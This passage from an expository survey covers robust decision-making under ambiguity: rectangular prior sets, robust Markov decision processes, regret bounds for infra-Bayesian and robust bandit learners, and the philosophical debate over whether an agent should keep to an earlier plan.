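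The agent could enlarge the set a second time to make it rectangular for the announcement about black. The range of probabilities for red would then widen from between 1/4 and 5/12 to between 3/14 and 25/54, but the set would no longer be rectangular for the announcement about yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object, in a passage that Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, that a sensible theory of updating should not be limited to cases where it works and leave out slight changes in the information. The objection is strongest when the agent can choose what to learn. Suppose it can bet on the urn with or without hearing whether the ball is yellow, and cannot randomise. If it uses the original set for the bet without the announcement and the hull for the bet with it, it values them at 2/3 and 7/12. It will then pay any fee below 1/12 to avoid the announcement, just like the sophisticated agent that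 never enlarged its set. If it uses the hull for both, it will pay nothing to avoid the announcement, but its ranking of bets on a single draw will then depend on an announcement it may never hear.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Control engineers adopted rectangular sets to make planning computationally feasible. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The planner maximises the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set of possible transition probabilities, such as all those within the confidence intervals around observed frequencies, and maximises the worst-case value of this total. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui,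 published the standard dynamic-programming treatments in 2005. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) brings together the main results since then.

A set is state-rectangular if it contains every combination of the transition probabilities it allows in separate states. It is state-action rectangular if it also contains every combination across the actions within a state. For example, one action might win a prize with an unknown probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If the set is only state-rectangular, nature (the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case) must use the same p for both actions, so choosing between them by a fair coin toss wins half the time. If the set is state-action rectangular, nature can choose p separately for each action and make both fail.

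With state-action rectangularity, the value v(s) of each state s satisfies

v(s) = max over actions a of ( min over P(· | s, a) of ( sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ) ),

where r is the reward. With state-rectangularity alone, the planner maximises over randomised actions, and nature chooses the transition probabilities for all actions in the state together. In both cases the planner can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ.

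Grand-Clément explains why this works from nature's side. Once the planner fixes a policy that depends only on the current state, nature faces a Markov decision process in which its actions are the transition probabilities. Rectangularity lets nature choose its action in each state independently of its actions in the others, as a planner always can, so the same algorithm finds nature's best reply.

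*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes nature as picking a new distribution at every transition, which makes the problem a two-player zero-sum game. In Grand-Clément's basic model, nature chooses once, before the start. If the set is convex and state-rectangular, the planner's best worst-case return is the same in both versions. The planner has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and nature gains nothing against such a policy by changing its choice on later visits.

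Without convexity, the two versions can differ greatly. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other leads to a state with no reward. The system then returns to the start, and the planner doesn't know which action is which. If the arrangement is permanent, the planner can choose at random once, learn which action is good, and take it from then on. With γ = 0.9, this is worth about 4.29. If nature can swap the actions before each choice, the planner learns nothing from one result about the next. The best strategy is then to toss a coin every time, which is worth about 2.37, and the Bellman equation gives this lower value.

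Rectangular sets are conservative partly because they stop the agent from using one observation as evidence about what comes next. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with a single observation. Suppose a signal is 0 with probability 0.9 under one prior and 0.1 under another. Under the first prior, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 after signal 0 and 0.1 after signal 1. Under the second, these two probabilities are swapped. If a correct guess earns 1, always guessing 1 has an expected payoff of 0.82 under both priors, because the signal that makes 1 likely is also the more likely signal. But the rectangular hull also contains a prior that makes the less favourable prediction after each signal. This lowers the worst-case expected payoff of guessing 1 to 0.1, so the agent tosses a coin instead, which has an expected payoff of 1/2.

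This caution suits some environments better than others. Appel and Kosoy mention a robot working among people whose behaviour may depend on their earlier encounters with it in ways that are hard to predict. Letting nature choose again is a fair way to model those people, but a poor way to model a machine with one unknown rate of wear that affects every state. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives shared parameters of this kind as a natural source of non-rectangular sets.

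### When the uncertainty is shared between states

A shared parameter can cause the same plan reversal as in the urn example. In another example from Grand-Clément, a fair coin flip puts the agent in state A or state B, where it makes a single decision. The payoffs in both states depend on the same unknown p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In A, the agent's best action earns 1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. In B, it can decline to bet or accept a gamble that earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

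The best plan is to accept the gamble in B with probability 1/2. Its value is

½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = 1/4

for every p, because the two states hedge each other. But an agent that finds itself in B and considers only that state gives this course of action a worst case of −1/2, so it declines. The plan to decline was worth ½ × (1 − p), which is 0 in the worst case, and the predictable regret is therefore 1/4. A rectangular set would give each state its own p. The agent would then plan to decline from the start and value the whole problem at 0.

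Grand-Clément proves that rectangularity is the weakest condition that rules out such cases in general. For a convex set of transition probabilities, the Bellman equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set is state-rectangular. State-rectangularity is also necessary to guarantee that some policy is best from every starting distribution. A planner with one fixed problem can sometimes do without it, because a weaker condition may be enough for a particular reward function.

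The alternative is hard to compute. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In the proof, the planner receives 1 whenever the system is in its starting state, and nature tries to keep the system away from that state. Nature can use only certain links between the n states, and the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to 1, so nature cannot choose each state's transitions independently. Nature does best with a tour that visits every state once before returning, which limits the planner's total discounted reward to 1/(1 − γⁿ). Determining whether nature can hold the reward to this value would show whether the network contains such a tour, which is a classic hard problem.

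Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating a policy is easy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example with finitely many steps, where evaluating a policy only requires solving two linear systems. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex sets, and works with a more regular family of sets instead.

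Rectangular transition probabilities may not be enough if the rewards are uncertain too. When only the rewards are uncertain, Grand-Clément solves the problem without any rectangularity. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when a state-action rectangular set of transition probabilities is combined with a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which applies to the whole system. The problem is hard because nature's choice of a reward function links the states again.

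Instead of maximising its worst-case return, a planner might minimise the furthest its return could fall short of that of the best policy for the true transition probabilities. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is NP-hard even with state-action rectangular sets.

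## Learning over many steps

Rectangular sets stop the agent from using past observations as evidence about what comes next, which a learner needs to do. Suppose one slot machine pays at least 0.6 per play on average and another at least 0.2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If nature can't swap the machines between plays, the agent can find the better one and guarantee nearly 0.6 per play in the long run.

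The theory of robust learning therefore treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. The arrangement of the machines is fixed, and the agent tries to learn it. Nature chooses how much a machine pays above its minimum, and can choose again on every play.

### The robust benchmark

In each round of a robust bandit problem, the agent picks an action x, sees an outcome y and receives a reward r(x, y). A hypothesis h assigns to every action a closed, convex set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. If h is true, nature draws each outcome from some distribution in h(x), but it can pick a different one each round and can react to everything the agent has done. The value of an action, and the best value the agent could guarantee if it knew h, are

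v_h(x) = min over distributions P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)]

V_h = max over actions x of v_h(x).

If h\* is the true hypothesis, the learning regret over T rounds is

T × V_h\* − E[total reward],

where nature makes the expected total as low as h\* allows. The agent learns if this quantity grows more slowly than T whichever hypothesis is true, because its average shortfall per round then shrinks to zero. In the slot machine example, the benchmark is 0.6 per play.

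This benchmark is lower than the usual one for problems with a reactive opponent, which is the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once. If nature behaves better than one hypothesis requires, a more favourable hypothesis may also be true. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows.

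A hypothesis of this kind only has to describe part of the environment. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* why this matters when learners face each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Learning to do well against every strategy in that class may require a strategy outside it. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. She may still have a true partial description of Bob's strategy, even if she has no true complete description.

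*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how a partial description can rule out foolish behaviour. Suppose action A always gives a reward 1 higher than action B, and the agent also receives a bonus of 3, whatever it does, when the round number is divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25 (about 39% of rounds). A flawed learner plays B for as long as the bonuses follow this pattern, so its reward averages about 1.18 per round.

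If all the learner's hypotheses are ordinary models with finitely many states, this pattern has almost no chance of continuing under any of them. The flaw then adds almost no regret, so a low-regret learner may have it. A hypothesis that puts no constraint on the bonuses doesn't expose the flaw either, because its benchmark is only 1 per round. The learner could also have the hypothesis that the bonus comes in every round divisible by 4 or 9, which is a third of all rounds, and possibly in others. This hypothesis has a benchmark of 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2 and allows the full pattern, so the flawed learner has a regret of about 0.82 per round. A learner with low regret on this hypothesis cannot have the flaw, even though the hypothesis doesn't predict every bonus.

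The article still describes the general guarantees as fairly weak. A learner may behave foolishly after good events that none of its hypotheses require, because a hostile nature would have prevented them. Low regret is also impossible if the agent can make irreversible mistakes. If the first action permanently leads to either the best or the worst rewards, and two hypotheses disagree about which action leads to which rewards, no policy does well under both.

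### What consistency contributes

Kosoy has defended dynamic consistency by arguing that regret bounds measure a learner's performance from the standpoint of its prior. An algorithm designed to meet such a bound should therefore stay consistent with that standpoint.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem about an agent that gives every hypothesis a positive weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average of worst-case values. If any policy can learn all the hypotheses, this one does. This policy minimizes the weighted average of regrets, and since no regret is negative, each is at most that average divided by the weight of its hypothesis. For example, if the average is 0.001 per round and a hypothesis has weight 0.05, its regret is at most 0.02 per round.

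An agent that updates with offsets can carry out this policy, but one that reverses its plans carries out a different policy, to which the theorem doesn't apply. If such an agent faces Hanany and Klibanoff's urn in each of T rounds and loses 1/12 each time by switching to black, its learning regret is T/12, so it never learns in the relevant sense.

But an agent can also reach the benchmark without updating any distribution. For finitely many actions, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a learner that plays the action with the highest average reward so far and tries the others at random, less and less often. Nature can't hold the best action's average reward below its guaranteed value for long. Nature can make another action look better only by giving it higher rewards, and if that action's average then falls below the guaranteed value, the learner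 switches.

This learner can handle the urn if it treats each complete plan for a round as one action. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the probability of red, α, is always 5/12. "Bet on red unless the ball is yellow" then averages 2/3, and the same plan with black averages 7/12, so the learner settles on the red plan. It accounts for the payment on yellow because it averages rewards over whole rounds, whereas an agent that updates mid-round needs the offset to account for that payment.

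Kosoy later said she doubted that infra-Bayesianism had needed an exact update rule to obtain its guarantees. She considers a good rule nice to have, but good learning algorithms seem more important to her in practice.

### Algorithms and their bounds

Keeping an average for each action doesn't work if there are infinitely many actions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. A hypothesis fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips, but not how those trips divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. The reward is higher when drivers spend less time waiting.

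Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of outcomes. The standard algorithms for adversarial problems allow the distribution to change, but they need either a short list of actions or a reward that varies regularly with the action. Here, drivers might abruptly change their route when a red light exceeds some length. Kosoy assumes regularity only in the sets of distributions. Each hypothesis constrains the average outcome with linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on a vector of unknown parameters.

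Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, assuming the worst that nature could do under that hypothesis, and repeats that hypothesis's best action. If the rewards are at least as high as the guaranteed value, the agent has no regret, even if the hypothesis is false. If they are much lower, the average outcome contradicts the hypothesis. After enough repetitions to narrow the set substantially, the algorithm drops the hypotheses that fit badly and chooses again. With D unknown parameters, it needs only about D² of these updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, before the remaining uncertainty has little effect on the reward.

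The resulting regret is of order D²√T, again ignoring logarithms, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T. The bound also depends on the angle at which the constraints cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. If they meet it at a shallow angle, a small error in a constraint can move the worst permitted outcome a long way. The regret grows only logarithmically with T if there is a gap between hypotheses. A gap means that whenever an optimistic hypothesis recommends an action that is suboptimal under the true hypothesis, their predicted average outcomes for that action differ by at least some fixed amount.

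Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to much more general sets of hypotheses. Their algorithm makes a forecast for every action, then chooses a distribution over actions by considering the hypotheses that nearly permit the forecast. It tries to earn almost as much as any of these hypotheses guarantees. If that isn't possible, it favours actions whose outcomes help tell the hypotheses apart.

The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the forecast lies outside the set that the hypothesis permits. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept profiting would eventually own more than this total, so the forecast errors cannot keep accumulating. With n hypotheses, the total squared error stays below ln(2n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ,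 however many rounds there are.

The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever forecasts of the reward are too high. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast satisfies the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has nothing to gain, and without the pessimistic bettor the agent would keep overestimating the reward.

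For Kosoy's linear problem, this method lowers the regret from order D²√T to D√T. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, it gives a regret of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so it became 100 times larger with a thousand times as many episodes, while the new bound becomes about 32 times larger. However, Appel and Kosoy do not provide an efficient way to run their algorithm.

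Kosoy and Pathak provide one for a version of the linear problem in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball. Their algorithm scores each action x by

min over outcomes y of ( r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y) ),

where the penalty p is large if the pair (x, y) is unlike anything the agent has recorded. The minimum therefore concentrates on bad outcomes that the data make credible. The agent repeats the action with the highest score until n times the penalty of its average outcome reaches 1, where n is the number of repetitions. It then adds that average to its record. Only about log T such blocks occur. Each costs about λ, and every round costs about a further 1/λ, for a total of λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes this about √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak initially had a bound of order T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T using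 their notes.

The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape formed by all distributions over a finite list) or if the actions form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

| Work | Problem | Order of learning regret | Efficient algorithm |
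|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear | D²√T | Not given |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear | D√T | Not given |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust Markov decision processes | H√(S³AT) | Not given |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear, with balls | √T | Yes |

None of these algorithms computes an offset. Kosoy's stores a set of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy's stores the bettors' wealth, and Kosoy and Pathak's stores a matrix that summarises past averages. They can do without offsets for two reasons. First, under any one hypothesis, nature chooses afresh each round, so the set of possible environments is rectangular across rounds and one round's payoffs don't affect which distribution is worst in the next. Second, the agent commits to a complete action within each round. When an episode has several steps, Appel and Kosoy treat a policy for the whole episode as that action.

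To follow the exact best policy for its weighted hypotheses, an agent would still need offsets or a fixed plan, because its new weights depend on what it would have earned on the excluded branches, even if each hypothesis is rectangular. But such policies usually take too much computation to find, and the regret bounds don't require them.

### An implementation with offsets

Aryal and colleagues built a learner that computes offsets. With only one a-measure, it exactly matched a Bayesian agent. Their other experiments test the learner with several a-measures.

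In one experiment, two slot machines pay 1 or nothing, and their chances of paying can change at every step. The first machine's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The robust agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it falls short of the better machine by an average of 0.3 per step, when the first machine's chance is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first machine can fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine, so the robust agent has an advantage only over agents with an unfortunate prior.

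Another experiment adds a trap. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must find out which is which. If the world is risky, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, but the robust agent doesn't. The greedy Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

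| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Robust | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 plays with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the trapped machine. Each such play then yields 9.6 less on average than a play of the other machine. The median robust agent therefore played the trapped machine once, and the median Bayesian with the wrong prior played it more than 60 times. Replacing greedy choice with Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, hardly helped this Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

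In a safe world, the better machine pays 0.4 more per play, so a regret of 39.6 means the robust agent played the worse machine 99 times. Its caution caused this loss, which is large compared with the 0.4 lost by a Bayesian with the right prior. In mostly risky worlds, the robust agent only equalled the greedy Bayesian with the right prior. It had a lower median regret than a Bayesian that combined the right prior with Thompson sampling (9.6 against 28.8), but a higher 95th percentile (144 against 124.8).

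Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world, a higher standard than the robust benchmark. If a single hypothesis covers both safe and risky worlds, the most an agent can guarantee is 0.3 per play, and this guarantee is the robust benchmark. Measured against it, the robust agent in a safe world has almost no regret, even though it has almost stopped learning because it avoids the machine that would show whether the world is safe. The robust benchmark doesn't reward the agent for learning what its hypothesis leaves to nature, so the choice of what to put inside a hypothesis matters a great deal.

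These experiments are evidence about worst-case choice, not offsets. The tasks have no changing state, and the agent never acts on an observation made partway through a round. Aryal and colleagues also did not test a robust agent that updates prior by prior. Such an agent might well have avoided the trap just as often, because the risky world is the worst case for the trapped machine with or without an offset.

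### A test that would isolate the offset

A better test would compare agents that have the same prior set and the same maxmin rule but update differently. It could use Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, with a new draw in each of 1,000 rounds. In every round, the program would fix α before the draw, announce whether the ball is yellow, and then ask for a bet. One agent would use offsets, one would update prior by prior, and one would keep the unscaled measures but set the offsets to zero. The last agent would show whether it is enough to remember how well each prior predicted the announcement. No agent would carry anything over between rounds.

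It would be useful to add the learner that treats "red" and "black" as complete plans and keeps their average rewards. If yellow pays 1 and no agent tosses a coin to choose its bet, the expected totals are:

| Agent | α = 1/4 in every round | α = 5/12 in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets | 667 | 667 |
| Prior-by-prior updating | 750 | 583 |
| Offsets set to zero | 750 | 583 |
| Averages of complete plans | Approaches 750 | Approaches 667 |

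If yellow pays nothing, the first three agents all bet on black and expect 333, so that version would serve as a control. A difference between these agents would suggest a programming error or some cause other than the offset.

The agent with offsets has the highest guaranteed total of the first three, but when α is 1/4, the agents that abandon their plan earn 83 more. Reporting only an average over values of α could therefore hide the effect of the offset or even make it appear reversed.

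The learner that keeps averages would eventually match the better plan in both columns, but it would lose some reward while comparing plans. So offsets would matter most when the agent faces a decision only a few times. To run the test, Aryal and colleagues would have to extend their program to decisions with several steps, which they list as future work.

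## Whether the earlier plan should bind

Offsets and supporting priors both make an agent's later choice follow its earlier plan. A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's theory questioned whether it should, by changing one payoff in the COPY and REVERSE HEADS problem. In the original, an agent that ignores the tails branch is indifferent between the two words once the coin has landed heads, so the plan only breaks a tie. The commenter supposed that saying "heads" after heads has a payoff of 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0.

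| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to say "tails" always, at the start | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Plan to match the coin, at the start | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Say "tails", after heads | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "heads", after heads | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best plan that doesn't randomise is still to always say "tails". But after heads, the agent can guarantee itself 0.1 by saying "heads", whereas the plan guarantees it nothing. With offsets, the agent would say "tails", because its values would again be 0.5 and 0.3. The commenter asked why a past self's protests should count for more than the present self's judgement.

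As before, the toss is no evidence about the environment, so the disagreement is only about whether the payoffs after tails still matter.

### Risks the agent has already borne

The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen gave the best-known defences of keeping to a plan. Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) is about people who violate expected utility even when they know the odds.

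Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains the standard example, the Allais paradox, in detail. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa divided each problem into two stages. There is an 89% chance that the problem ends at the first stage, paying $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Otherwise, the person chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. This second stage is the same in both problems, yet most people's preferences favour the sure $1 million in the first and the gamble in the second. The urn has the same structure, with the yellow balls in place of the 89% chance.

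A consequentialist insists on the same choice in both problems. Machina objects that this assumes preferences can be divided branch by branch, which is the point in dispute. If they can't, a risk the person has borne can still affect what they want now, even though it came to nothing. In the usual illustration, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. If the losing child asks for another toss, she can reasonably refuse, because that child has had a fair chance.

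The robust agent is harder to defend in this way because it values only payoffs, whereas the mother values the chance itself. The agent may be disappointed to have missed the payment on yellow, but that disappointment would make a bet on red and a bet on black worse by the same amount. The payment favours red only because it hedged that bet, so the agent needs a reason to respect a hedge that can no longer pay.

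The best reason to keep to the earlier plan is that its guarantee holds only if the agent follows the whole plan. In COPY, an agent that always says "tails" earns its whole 0.5 when the coin lands tails. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns most of its 0.75 when the coin lands heads. The action after each outcome therefore protects the agent in the environment where the action after the other outcome does badly. An agent that will say "heads" after heads is guaranteed only the 0.3 from matching the coin, so it never had the guarantee of 0.5. The consequentialist can answer that this guarantee is an average over both outcomes of the toss, and the agent now knows that one of them did not happen.

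### Resolve and loyalty to the prior

Machina's agent keeps to its plan because its later preferences depend on the risks it has already borne. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, also allows an agent to follow its plan when it would later prefer to do something else. He sees this as coordination between a person's present and future selves.

Lotito illustrates the idea with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Never starting would be second best, and addiction would be worst. But once they start, they will prefer to continue. A naive person becomes an addict, and a sophisticated one never starts. A resolute person starts, then stops as planned.

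Resolve is a poor strategy for the drug user because addiction may destroy the ability to stop. But if the robust agent's prior set is only a mental construct, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued, nothing should prevent the agent from carrying out its plan, so their argument also supports McClennen.

Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, objects that resolute choice creates a conflict between using a theory of rationality to guide action and using it to assess action. The conflict arises because the perspectives of planning and acting clash. In the commenter's problem, someone who judges the whole course of action before the toss will criticise the agent for saying "heads". But the agent has to decide after seeing the coin, when "tails" has the lower worst case.

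Kosoy replied to the commenter that one could make the same complaint about ordinary Bayesian updating. Priors are subjective, so one could ask why a person's present beliefs should follow from past ones by Bayes' rule, and some people think they need not. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, so a critic who dismisses consistency gives up the usual argument for Bayes' rule.

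This reply only partly succeeds. An agent that conditions each of its priors already lets its past self determine its beliefs, so the critic can't consistently ignore the past self altogether. But an agent with one prior can follow its earlier plan more easily, because the planned act is still the best of its remaining options after it updates. In the commenter's problem, the robust agent has to act against its present judgement to follow the plan. Kosoy's comparison doesn't show that the agent has as much reason to follow its past self's hedges as to rely on its past self's beliefs.

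Another participant asked what the commenter would do in a one-off and in a repeated counterfactual mugging, and whether the commenter would pay beforehand for a way to make their later self hand over the money. Many people would, but this shows only that commitment is valuable before the coin lands. Someone who denies that the plan still binds afterwards can accept that.

### Ignoring what can no longer happen

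Consequentialism is appealing because nothing the agent does after heads can change what it would have received after tails. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that giving up consequentialism is not incoherent, but he objects to what this can do to an agent's apparent beliefs.

His example is an urn in which a third of the balls are black, at most a third are red, and the rest are yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 1. A yellow ball also pays 1 in one version and pays nothing in the other.

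When yellow pays 1, the plans to bet on red and on black both have a worst-case value of 2/3. If the agent chooses red and uses Hanany and Klibanoff's ambiguity-maximising rule to keep its plan, then after "not yellow" it retains only the prior that gives the three colours equal probability, since every other prior makes black more likely than red. It therefore treats the bet as having known, even odds. When yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black and retains all its priors, so the chance of black can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The urn and the announcement are the same in both versions, but the agent's uncertainty about the odds depends on what yellow pays.

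Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on how much information a person has and how reliable it is. A payment the agent can no longer receive gives no information about the urn, so Siniscalchi considers this result a serious drawback of dynamic consistency. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for people who violate expected utility but still assign definite probabilities to events. They can let a missed payment affect their choices without changing their view of which event is more likely. Machina's defence therefore works better for known odds than for the sets of priors a robust agent uses.

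The objection is weaker against offsets, because an agent that uses them keeps the same priors in both versions of the problem. The lost payment still affects the agent's choice, but it doesn't make the agent more certain about the urn.

### Planning around a change of mind

Siniscalchi prefers to keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. His agent uses consistent planning, another name for sophisticated choice.

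In the commenter's problem, such an agent foresees that it will say "heads" after heads, so its best remaining plan is to match the coin, which is worth 0.3. It would pay up to 0.2 to have "tails" recorded as its answer in advance. It would pay the same not to see the coin, because without seeing it, it would say "tails" every time.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe this kind of refusal as aversion to information. Siniscalchi replies that the agent's two options differ in more than information, because an agent that sees the coin also loses the power to commit itself. He compares this to a choice between a sure payment of 2 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Someone who takes the gamble need not like risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. Measuring an attitude to information would require holding the agent's power to commit constant.

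He illustrates the trade-off with an urn that has 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Bet U pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, and bet D pays 10 if it is red. The agent can choose without any information or first learn whether the ball is yellow.

| Situation | What the agent does | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| No information | U | 3.33 |
| Information, with commitment | D after "not yellow", U after "yellow" | 6.67 |
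| Information, without commitment | U after either announcement | 3.33 |

The information would double the worst-case value for an agent that could commit. Without commitment, the agent switches to U after "not yellow" and gains nothing, so it is indifferent to hearing the announcement. In a richer example from Siniscalchi, an agent that cannot commit loses only part of the information's value.

Siniscalchi accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test of whether a choice would embarrass the person who made it, but wants to apply it earlier. Siniscalchi argues that the agent should first reconsider its preferences for as long as it likes, and that the theorist should study only those that survive. If the agent still prefers one thing before the observation and another after it, the theorist has no further grounds for calling it irrational. Siniscalchi makes an exception for naive choice, because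 it can lead to an outcome that is worse in every state.

He also rejects the contrast between this agent and a smoker who throws away cigarettes. A craving and a preference for black over red both come from processes in the brain, and he sees no objective way to call one a legitimate reason for commitment and the other a mistake.

This defends the sophisticated agent against the charge of incoherence, but is little help to someone still deciding how to choose. A person who reconsiders in good faith may want to know which of the two preferences to revise, and the test doesn't settle that. The sophisticated agent also still gets 0.3, when a resolute one could guarantee 0.5.

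Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes more to the critics, agreeing that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. In his view, a rational agent facing unknown odds aims for robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity as such. What counts as robust depends on the context of the decision, so the agent may legitimately violate standard conditions on consistent choice. If the theorist imposes those conditions anyway, the result is ambiguity aversion, which Nehring calls a semi-rational response.

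### What the agent expected to learn

Hill tries to show that there is no conflict by asking which observations the agent had planned for. His investor thinks that the drug company may announce nothing. She could prefer one bet after hearing that the drug did not perform badly and another after hearing nothing. Her initial preference will then agree with one later preference and disagree with the other, but this is not a reversal, because she had planned for both possibilities and her choice depends on which one occurs.

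Hill uses the same idea to explain why an agent might refuse free information. On his account, the agent refuses only when the information would interfere with something else it expected to learn. For example, an investor who expects full trial results might decline an early bulletin that would replace them. The information then has an opportunity cost, so refusing it is not absurd.

If the agent expects exactly the observations in the theorist's tree, the form that Hill requires of its prior set is essentially rectangularity. In the commenter's problem, the agent would then have to allow for COPY after heads combined with REVERSE HEADS after tails. At the start, always saying "tails" would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and matching the coin 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The agent would plan to match the coin and would then do so.

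But the problem specifies that a single environment determines the payoffs after both heads and tails. An agent that believes this has a non-rectangular set of beliefs, and Hill would infer that it must expect some observation besides the coin. Nothing in the problem suggests one. His account is more useful for real decisions, where an analyst can easily misjudge what a client expects to learn. He suggests that they first agree on the possible observations, and that this agreement then justifies restricting the client's beliefs to a rectangular set.

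### When the agent revises its model

Another compromise is to let a plan bind only while the agent keeps the world model it based the plan on. One participant in the discussion of Kosoy and Appel's theory took this view of agents with limited capacity, which may have to change their models fundamentally when they meet something new. The participant considered Dutch books the strongest argument for dynamic consistency, but a Dutch book requires the agent to return to a situation much like its starting one, which a fundamental change of model seldom allows. It might then be enough to require that the agent not lose too much through inconsistency. Kosoy saw no need for this weaker requirement because the theory already satisfies dynamic consistency.

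Kosoy does allow for cases where the past self has reason to trust the present self's reasoning more than its own. For instance, an agent might run a computation and change its beliefs about the outside world because of the result. Viewed on its own, that change in beliefs may not follow Bayes' rule. But the agent should still be unable to predict the change, because if it could, it would already have changed its beliefs.

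This condition distinguishes a change of model from the reversals in the urn problem and the commenter's problem. In both problems, the agent can predict its switch before it observes anything, so the switch doesn't reflect a discovery.

*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) describes how an agent might revise its model after a real surprise. It opens with the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs remarking in August 2007 that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. An investor who gave such events almost no probability can still condition on them by Bayes' rule, but would then keep relying on a model that had just failed badly.

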